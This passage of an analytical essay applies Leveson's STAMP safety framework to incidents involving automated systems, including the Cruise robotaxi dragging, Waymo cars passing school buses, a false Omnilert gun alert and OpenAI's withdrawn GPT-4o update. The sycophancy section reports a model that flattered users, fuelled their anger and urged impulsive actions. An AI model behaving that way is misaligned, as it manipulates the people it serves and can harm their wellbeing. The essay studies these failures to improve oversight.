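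### Requirements that nobody wrote

Developers often write no requirements for a learned model's behaviour, and its training examples don't settle what it should do in situations unlike any of them. Kroll and colleagues think developers are partly responsible for this, because the belief that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software engineering has led many of them to abandon requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what a system must do.

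This is a problem for the sorting procedure, in which the first step is to check whether anyone stated the constraint. For a learned model the answer will nearly always be no, so nearly every failure will be classified as a missing constraint, and the category will no longer be very informative. Kroll and colleagues raise as an open question whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that are "specified inductively rather than procedurally". They also ask whether STAMP is useful for AI at all, and whether describing social and ethical harms in engineering language loses too much of what activists and policymakers care about.

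Some work already addresses whether STAMP is useful for AI. Kroll and colleagues cite several groups that have applied systems-safety methods to AI, including Dobbe. Dobbe's analysis of the Dutch benefits scandal shows that an analyst can at least describe such a system in Leveson's terms. This work does not settle whether the tools need to change.

STAMP offers a partial answer because it places constraints on the system, so nobody has to specify the inside of a neural network. An analyst can write "The car must not move while a person may be underneath it" in plain language, and ordinary code outside the network can enforce it. Kroll and colleagues themselves point out that controls against failure may come from outside the model. The difficulty remains, however, because the car can detect a person only through its sensors and learned models. Analysts may therefore need to change how they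 word constraints more than they change STAMP's diagrams. A constraint that depends on a learned judgement should also specify what happens when that judgement is uncertain or wrong.

Looking for constraints in more places can also make the sorting question useful again. These include hand-written rules around the model, and test thresholds and launch criteria if failing them can stop a release. Some AI developers have all of these and others have none, so the question can distinguish one failure from another.

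### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports on the accident with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical root cause. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines and added the safety engineering lessons that both firms had treated as outside their scope.

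The Cruise car, which had no passengers, and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Both set off when it turned green. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk while the Cruise car is accelerating through about 5.5 mph |
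| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, and the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic blocking her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering at about 19.1 mph |
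| 0 | The front bumper hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. If the wheel speeds had not triggered a stop, the automated car might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

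Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's collision detection system chose a response to an impact based on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidars, the laser sensors the system relied on for tracking. The software placed her beside the car, classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

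### A missing rule or a false picture?

One reading is that the car lacked an adequate constraint against moving after it had hit a person. The software lost track of her several times, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what the car did after the impact, because the collision system treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, the same category as a pedestrian. Although the software was treating her as a person, its rules let the car drive on because it had classified the impact as coming from the side.

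The designers had probably identified the hazard but constrained it too weakly. Their rule kept the car still after some collisions, depending on where the impact came. Even if the car really had hit her with its side, she might have fallen under a wheel. Koopman argues that a car should not move until the system knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath the car. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

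Cruise's preparations for its meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also support this reading. Its talking points for the morning after the crash included the line "We have not identified a fault in AV response", and notes from the preparatory meeting describe a pullover as the "design response" to a minor collision. Yet somebody at the meeting with the agency said that the last thing anyone would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants differ on which side said this but agree that the other side concurred, so the need for a constraint against it was obvious once someone described the situation.

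The other reading is that the constraint was good enough and the process model was false. If the software had correctly recorded a frontal collision with a vulnerable road user, it would have made an emergency stop. In STAMP's terms this is a control flaw, caused by poor feedback and a map error. Exponent takes this view when it names the "inaccurate determination" of a side collision as the root cause of the second movement. The car had some of the missing information. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

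Correcting either problem would probably have prevented the dragging, so we can't tell from the accident alone which reading is right. But the missing constraint seems the more useful finding. Better tracking would prevent this particular mistake, while a rule against moving would protect people from many mistakes about where they are, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Koopman similarly argues that map errors are inevitable, so the system has to be safe despite them.

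The best objection to a strict rule is that it could stop cars unnecessarily. Because the software treated small unknown objects as people, a car that hit a cardboard box might have had to stop in traffic until somebody checked. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving again quickly. He proposes that the car wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, and one later described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and being able to "see and hear the bumps". But the car had started to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Waiting a few seconds for a person with the authority to keep it still would have caused very little disruption.

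The recall doesn't settle the disagreement either. Cruise reported the defect in all 950 copies of its driverless software and said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the same situation. The updated subsystem both detects collisions and chooses the response, and Cruise did not specify which function it had changed. NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records that it closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating, so it did not have to answer that broader question.

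That broader question involves another possible missing constraint. The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that two other road users might hit each other. Exponent considers the car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane a contributing factor, but doubts that a human driver could have avoided hitting her. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided the impact, and that the car had earlier accelerated while she was crossing directly ahead of it. The car accelerated because a learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of its way in time.

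Koopman thinks this acceleration conflicted with California's vehicle code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down, or take other action, as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Cruise could dispute this by pointing to the words "as necessary". If Koopman is right, the legislature knew the constraint, but it never fully reached the controller.

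Readers have reason to treat the two commissioned reports with some caution. Exponent relied on information from Cruise, and the public version of its report omits much of the detail on how the car chose its response, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the rule was. Cruise also asked Exponent for a technical root cause, so the investigation was likely to stop at the car's own systems rather than extend to whoever approved the pullover rule. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

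Cruise's behaviour after the crash was mostly a control flaw rather than a missing constraint, because Cruise already had a duty to report and did not carry it out properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the first meetings with officials. The staff who gave the briefings planned to let a video "speak for itself", but connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging themselves. Koopman notes that Cruise also left the dragging out of its first mandatory written report to NHTSA.

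### A chatbot update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI does not report that anyone came to harm, so in STAMP's terms its account establishes a hazard rather than a loss. However, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledges risks to mental health.

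OpenAI first blamed the training objective, saying in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account, published a few days later, explains the training in more detail. After its initial training, a model writes responses, developers score them using reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. If this early assessment is right, the update resembles a system accident, because the problem came from the changes in combination.

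The objective explains why the model became sycophantic, but not why OpenAI released it. Before a launch, the company ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, checked it against safety standards and tried it on a small number of users. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and its researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated results were good and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence because people often like flattery.

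The missing launch criterion was roughly that OpenAI should not release an update that is markedly more sycophantic than the version it replaces, or one whose sycophancy nobody has measured. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company could therefore argue that this was a control flaw, because it had the constraint but lacked the feedback needed to enforce it. That is a reasonable description of the company as a whole. But the people approving the launch had no way to tell whether the update met the rule, so for them it was not yet a constraint they could use to stop a release.

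Measuring sycophancy would not have been enough if managers could ignore the result, as they overrode the testers' doubts. OpenAI promised afterwards to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in how large technology companies keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and they hold back new features if a service exceeds the limit. They can often override the rule, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult and require a written review. Such a rule is easier to write for downtime, which engineers can measure, than for sycophancy, because reasonable people disagree about when support becomes flattery.

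A sycophancy test is also a set of examples, so it doesn't remove the problem of learned specifications. Developers can set a pass mark and block the launch of a model that falls below it, but the result only covers behaviour similar to what they thought to include. For instance, a model that encourages an angry user to quit a job that night could easily pass a test made up of obvious flattery.

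## Control flaws: commands, feedback and coordination that fail to enforce a constraint

A control flaw, in the narrow sense, is a failure to enforce an existing safety constraint that would have prevented the loss. Fixing one is different from adding a missing constraint. For example, if fog hides a red railway signal, repeating the rule that drivers must not pass it does little to help.

Poor feedback is a control flaw rather than a missing constraint if the information the controller needed existed anywhere in the control structure. A controller has to be able to tell whether it is meeting a constraint, and the driver in the fog example could not. But the signaller knew the signal was red, so the railway had the information and failed to get it to the driver.

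### Where the loop can break

A controller may give the wrong command or none at all. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, describes body-camera video of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo robotaxi out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. Drivers should make way for emergency crews, but apparently neither the software nor Waymo's staff got the car to move in time.

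A controller can also give a correct command that is not carried out. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in uncertain situations and can reject the staff's suggestions. This protects against bad advice, but if a car rejected a correct suggestion to stay where it was, it would fail to carry out a correct command.

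Feedback can be absent, late or false. Leveson writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." When Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Legislators who want to regulate the practice therefore lack a basic measurement of it. Feedback can also be late, as it is between a car and its remote staff. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts the median delay at about 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. In Dobbe's predictive policing example, the feedback was false because the arrest records partly measured where the police had been.

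Finally, two controllers can each rely on the other. A moderator may approve posts quickly because a classifier has already screened them, while the classifier's developers may tolerate its misses because a moderator will review the posts.

### Boundary areas, overlap areas and time lags

Leplat's distinction between boundary and overlap areas helps investigators know what to look for. In a boundary area, the usual failure is a missing command, because each side thinks the job belongs to the other. Leveson gives the example of a Milstar satellite lost because of wrong data on a tape loaded into the launch vehicle's software. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it.

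In an overlap area, the two controllers' commands can conflict or leave a gap in control. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area north of it thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

Leplat found that 67% of the technical incidents with material damage in his steel industry study happened where two groups worked together, although such places were a small part of the total. This may point to poor coordination, but the work in those places may also be more dangerous in itself. Faverge suggested that coordination problems increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager. In the Black Hawk case, an Army base controlled the helicopters and an Air Force base controlled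 everything else in that airspace, so the first common manager was many levels above them.

Time lags can make a control loop fail even when every command and reading is correct. In a heating system, the boiler may take a minute to respond to a command, the room then warms slowly, and the thermometer may take a reading only every few minutes. The first two delays mean the controller has to turn on the heat before the room gets too cold. Because readings are infrequent, it also has to estimate when an earlier command has taken effect, or it will keep heating a room that is already warm.

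Whether a lag matters depends on how fast the process changes. A car at 35 mph covers about four metres in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length would be a serious problem for someone steering it from abroad. The same delay hardly matters to someone answering a question from a parked car. A similar problem arises when AI agents act faster than people can review their actions. Lags are longest at the top of the control structure, where a standard can take years to change. Leveson notes that a common remedy is to give authority to lower levels, where people see trouble sooner.

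### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police handcuffed and searched a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after the gun-detection system Omnilert flagged his bag of crisps. Omnilert analyses pictures from more than 7,000 school cameras.

The school system and the county police gave a joint account in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. Within two minutes, three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first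 officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

It is less clear who knew about the cancellation. Other administrators and staff receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", so they should have been sent a notice. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal did not know the incident had been cleared, while ABC 17 News reported that she "didn't immediately realize" it. If both accounts are right, the message was sent, but eleven minutes later she had not seen it or had not taken it in. Nothing in the joint account suggests that the resource officer or the precinct knew either.

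Omnilert's spokesperson said that the company's monitoring team had also reviewed the image of "what appeared to be a firearm", and that the object closely resembled a gun. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security* quotes the company attributing the resemblance to the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way the student was holding it. The student, who also saw the picture, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. The company expressed regret, but its spokesperson and school officials both said that the technology had worked as intended.

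The control structure has two routes from the camera to the police. On the official route, the detector sends an alert to the Department of School Safety, whose staff either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it and take no further action. On the other route, the same alert reaches the principal, who can speak to the resource officer, who can call the precinct. The check on the official route worked, but the route through the principal had no check, and the cancellation did not stop anything on it.

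Coordination therefore failed between the safety department's cancellation and the principal's decision to report the alert. This is an overlap area, because the department and the principal could each trigger a police response to the same alert. The district may have thought of the principal's notice as information rather than an instruction, but a principal who is told that someone on campus may have a gun, and believes the danger is real, has good reason to call for help.

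The police department could also have caught the mistake. One of the three reviewers worked with the department and knew the alert was false about 17 minutes before its officer reached the school, but that information apparently never reached the precinct.

A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, so people would have to rely on cancellations less often. It would not have fixed this loop, because any detector used on thousands of cameras will sometimes be wrong. Requiring whoever takes the call to check the alert's current status would have prevented the search, however bad the picture was.

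This may instead have been a missing constraint, because perhaps no rule told the principal to check before involving the police. The school system's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol. A week later, the joint statement promised steps to make staff "fully understand and follow established protocols", which suggests that somebody had not. It also said that administrators with concerns would contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools directly. The principal's report was a control flaw if that rule already existed, and the result of a missing constraint if the rule was new. Either way, there was a control flaw at the district level, because the district intended a cancelled alert to end the matter but had not arranged for it to do so.

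The promised remedies are mostly reminders: annual training on what the notices mean, and a reminder to resource officers about after-hours procedures. These may help for a while, but they leave the principal's route open and depend on people remembering a rule during what they believe is an armed emergency.

### Waymo and the school buses: the driving software

At Kenwood, people failed to pass on a correct decision, whereas in the Waymo cases the car often made the correct decision itself and then abandoned it.

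Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The rule is specific, and a driver can tell from the flashing lights and extended stop arm whether it applies, so it is hard to argue that the constraint was missing for the car as a whole.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report.

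Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects. The software had long included features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

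This is a clear example of what Leplat called asynchronous evolution. The rule about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until the predictions changed, when it began to override the rule about stopping. The software itself lacked a constraint ensuring that staying stopped for a bus took precedence over getting out of its way. But Waymo as a company already had that constraint from the law, and its control algorithm did not enforce it.

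The company then took about eight weeks to complete a repair:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event; Waymo's own monitoring detects it |
| October | Engineers identify the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in stages |
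| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's cars kept meeting school buses during those eight weeks, though that is not obviously a long time to diagnose and test a change to driving software. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district in Texas asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

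Pausing at those hours would have been a crude but quick command, and it would have worked whether or not the engineers had found the right cause. Waymo could reply that the risk was small, since its safety chief said its cars safely pass through "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). The dispute also shows the limits of Leveson's remedy for time lags. The school district could see violations quickly through its bus cameras, but it had no authority over the cars.

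The district complained that five of the 19 violations it had documented came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, 2025). Some of those cars may have been waiting for the update, which Waymo did not finish installing until 17 November, but that delay cannot explain what happened in January.

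### The exchange with remote staff

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the preliminary facts of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

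This fault differs from the one in the recall. In the earlier cases, according to Waymo, the car drove on because its software classified it as being in the way. On 12 January, the software had not determined whether the bus's signals were on, so it sent a query, and the car stayed stopped until it received a false answer. The software fix prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the road, but this helps only if the software registers that the bus's signals are on.

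The agent's role affects how an analyst classifies the flaw. Waymo describes remote assistance as advice, and the car's question was about a fact rather than permission to drive. By that description, the agent served as an extra sensor and supplied false feedback. If the agent was in effect deciding whether the car could go, the answer was a wrong command. Waymo's description probably fits the wording of the question better, but it does little to excuse the company, because a controller that relies on a sensor is responsible for checking whether the reading makes sense.

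In a similar dispute about responsibility, Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that all seven companies said their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, and that the NTSB's facts cast doubt on this. The doubt seems justified, because a car can reject advice that conflicts with its assessment of the scene, but it requests help when that assessment is uncertain. The safeguard is therefore weakest in the cases that reach a remote agent. If agents also assume that the car will catch their mistakes, the decision falls in an overlap area where each side relies on the other.

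One fix would be to require a second opinion before the car passes anything that might be a loading bus. Another would be to keep the car stopped while its own cameras appear to show a flashing light or an extended arm. Either would sometimes leave a car waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus. These delays seem minor compared with the risk of hitting a child, though they would be more frequent if the cars often mistook other vehicles for loading buses.

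It is not yet known why the agent said no. The connection's usual delay is a poor explanation, since the car was stationary and the bus was still showing its signals when the answer arrived. Workload may have contributed. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but their workload can't be judged from that ratio without knowing how often cars ask for help. The agent's screen might also have shown the bus unclearly. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than the evidence, because the NTSB had not determined a cause. Blaming the person who supervises a machine can end an inquiry too early.

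NHTSA had recognised before this incident that remote staff might matter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". NHTSA asked what criteria the car or the remote staff used to decide whether to proceed past a bus, and how Waymo changed the screens those staff use. A week later, Waymo's recall covered only the driving software, which was one part of the control loop NHTSA was investigating.

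### After the fix

The incidents continued, and the NTSB added one from 25 March 2026 to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

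This shows that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but not that it had no effect. About two months passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and nearly a year has passed since, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer. Checking whether they did would require the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has marked the total as confidential.

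Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but that period includes the schools' summer holidays, and citations count only the violations that somebody recorded and chose to penalise. The causes of the later incidents are unknown. They might include more wrong answers from remote staff, a leftover fault in the software, or a new interaction between the two. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. By then, Waymo will probably have replaced the software many times.

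### When "each part worked" is a defence

A company can fairly defend itself by showing that its part met its specification if it supplied only that part, told its customer what mistakes to expect and had no say in how the customer connected the part to the rest of the system. Omnilert has some claim to this defence for the false alarm itself, because its detector is meant to flag things that look like guns so that people can check them, and people did check this alert.

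The defence is weaker for what happened next. Omnilert's system sent notices to staff who had no part in the review, and a notice that did not make the cancellation obvious would be a design problem. Omnilert's responsibility for this depends on whether the company or the school district decided who received the notices and what they looked like. The district ran the whole arrangement, so "the technology worked as intended" is hardly a defence for it. If the detector and the reviewers both did their jobs and police still searched a student, the fault lay in connections that the district was responsible for designing.

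Waymo similarly claimed in its recall report to NHTSA that the sensors designed to detect people and avoid collisions "remained fully functional" while its cars drove past school buses. That matters for the risk of hitting someone, and no collisions occurred. But if a child steps out from behind a bus, working sensors may not detect them in time for the car to stop. This is why the law requires even attentive drivers to wait.

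Waymo is also less able than Omnilert to point to another party's role, because it owns the cars, writes the driving software and runs the remote assistance. On 12 January, the car stopped when it should have, sent a sensible question to remote assistance and acted on the reply. The person who replied made a mistake, but Waymo had designed the exchange so that one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

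## Wrong assumptions about the operating environment

A wrong environmental assumption is a belief about operating conditions, built into a design or process model, that was false from the start or became false later. These conditions include who uses the system, what surrounds it and how much work reaches it at once. Engineers have to make assumptions about them. Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers judge whether a component is correct by how it behaves under assumed conditions, so their judgment depends on having considered the right conditions.

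### False from the start, false later, false for a moment

Some assumptions are already false when designers make them. One example is software for an automated car that makes no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings, since people already crossed elsewhere when the software was written. A reviewer could have found the mistake before release by comparing the design with an ordinary street.

Other assumptions start out true and later become false. In Leveson's pacemaker example, the assumption that only adults would receive the device held until doctors began implanting it in children. No review before release could have caught this change, so someone had to keep checking the assumption afterwards.

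Many assumptions become false through what Leplat calls asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Leveson gives the example of SOHO, a solar observatory in space. Its operators lost contact with it in 1998, partly because nobody had told them about a functional change to a procedure for spinning down the gyroscopes. The term also covers cases where one part of a well-designed system deteriorates while people continue to rely on it.

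When one part of a system changes, adjusting the other parts to match doesn't always help. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) discusses the Bhopal plant, whose designers had assumed that a refrigeration unit would keep the stored chemical cool. When the plant turned the unit off, probably to save money, somebody also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. The alarm now matched the warmer tank, but it could no longer give early warning that the tank was heating up.

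A process model can also be wrong only briefly. In one of Leveson's examples, an aircraft's computer had not registered that the aircraft had landed, so it overrode the pilots' attempts to brake. Feedback should correct this kind of error about the current state within seconds. Such a mismatch is normally a control flaw, and the remedy is better or faster feedback. The Cruise car's error about where it had hit the pedestrian is of the same kind. A brief mismatch points to a wrong assumption about the environment only if the designers relied on a limit to the mismatch and conditions exceeded it. The designers of TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system, have to allow for the time a pilot takes to respond. If they allowed five seconds and pilots routinely took ten, the assumption about pilots would be wrong even if every sensor worked.

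### Distribution shift and operational design domain

Machine-learning developers call part of this problem distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ statistically from its training data. For example, a model trained on X-rays of adults may start to receive X-rays of children. Developers can often detect the shift automatically by comparing incoming data with the training data.

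Comparing the data a model receives in use with its training data can miss wrong assumptions in two ways. The comparison covers only what appears in the data, so it won't reveal that a hospital has halved the staff who check the model's output. It also uses the training data as the standard, so if a false belief shaped that data, the data in use may match it perfectly and trigger no alarm. A monitor can also raise alarms about changes that no safety constraint depends on.

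An operational design domain is the conditions in which a manufacturer intends an automated vehicle to work, such as areas, types of road, speeds and weather. California publishes a description of this domain for each company with a permit, as Waymo (2026) noted in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission. The description lets a regulator check whether a car was outside its domain when it crashed.

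An operational design domain usually describes what one vehicle can handle. A car's domain may correctly include dark traffic signals even if no one has considered what happens when hundreds of cars meet them in the same hour. A domain also may not record the assumptions behind its limits or name anyone to check those assumptions. A label restricting a pacemaker to adults would be useful, but the manufacturer would still need a way to learn whether doctors were ignoring it.

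### Turning assumptions into warnings

Leveson proposes writing the assumptions down during design and monitoring them for as long as the system runs. She adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak, and that somebody must act to prevent an accident.

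Engineers can deal with the risk of a wrong assumption in several ways. A shaping action, such as an interlock that forces two events to happen in the right order, helps keep the assumption true. A hedging action prepares for the case where it fails. A signpost is a foreseeable change, such as new construction near a plant, for which engineers plan a response in advance. Assumption checking looks for unplanned changes. For each indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption behind it, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds.

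She illustrates this with a specification she wrote for TCAS. One requirement is that it must work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The recorded assumption is that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would not become denser for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that number, so somebody has to redo them if traffic exceeds it. Another assumption is that all aircraft carry working transponders. TCAS can't display an aircraft without one, so a new type of aircraft that lacks a transponder could make the system less safe even if TCAS itself hasn't changed.

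Leveson also applies the idea to the 2002 collision over southern Germany, where one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the ground controller. The designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if the instructions conflicted, and that airlines would train them to do so. But the Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time. The airline had not provided the training for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. Leveson argues that these departures from the assumptions could have served as leading indicators. She has the benefit of hindsight, but the staffing, at least, would have been easy to check from a night roster.

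Systems rest on so many assumptions that some have to take priority. Leveson advises against ranking them by estimated probability, because such estimates have a poor record. Boeing assumed that its 787 would have one battery event of a certain kind per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. She would instead ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and give priority to those whose failure would lead to the worst hazards. This avoids false precision but still requires judgement. Leveson excludes a meteorite hitting an aircraft, for example, although it could happen, and she accepts that plausibility is in a sense a substitute for likelihood.

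A warning is useless unless somebody acts on it. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, auditors noted most of the practices that would lead to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure that the plant corrected them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from remote assistance that it could proceed, and waited until an agent replied.

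The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the records of the city's fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the electrical substation where the outage began and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
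| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

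Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car, though one car could stop several times. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

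Waymo has not published the volume of requests it designed for. It described a "concentrated spike" in its first account and requests that "markedly exceed typical request volume" in its filing, but gave no number for the spike or for a typical day. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

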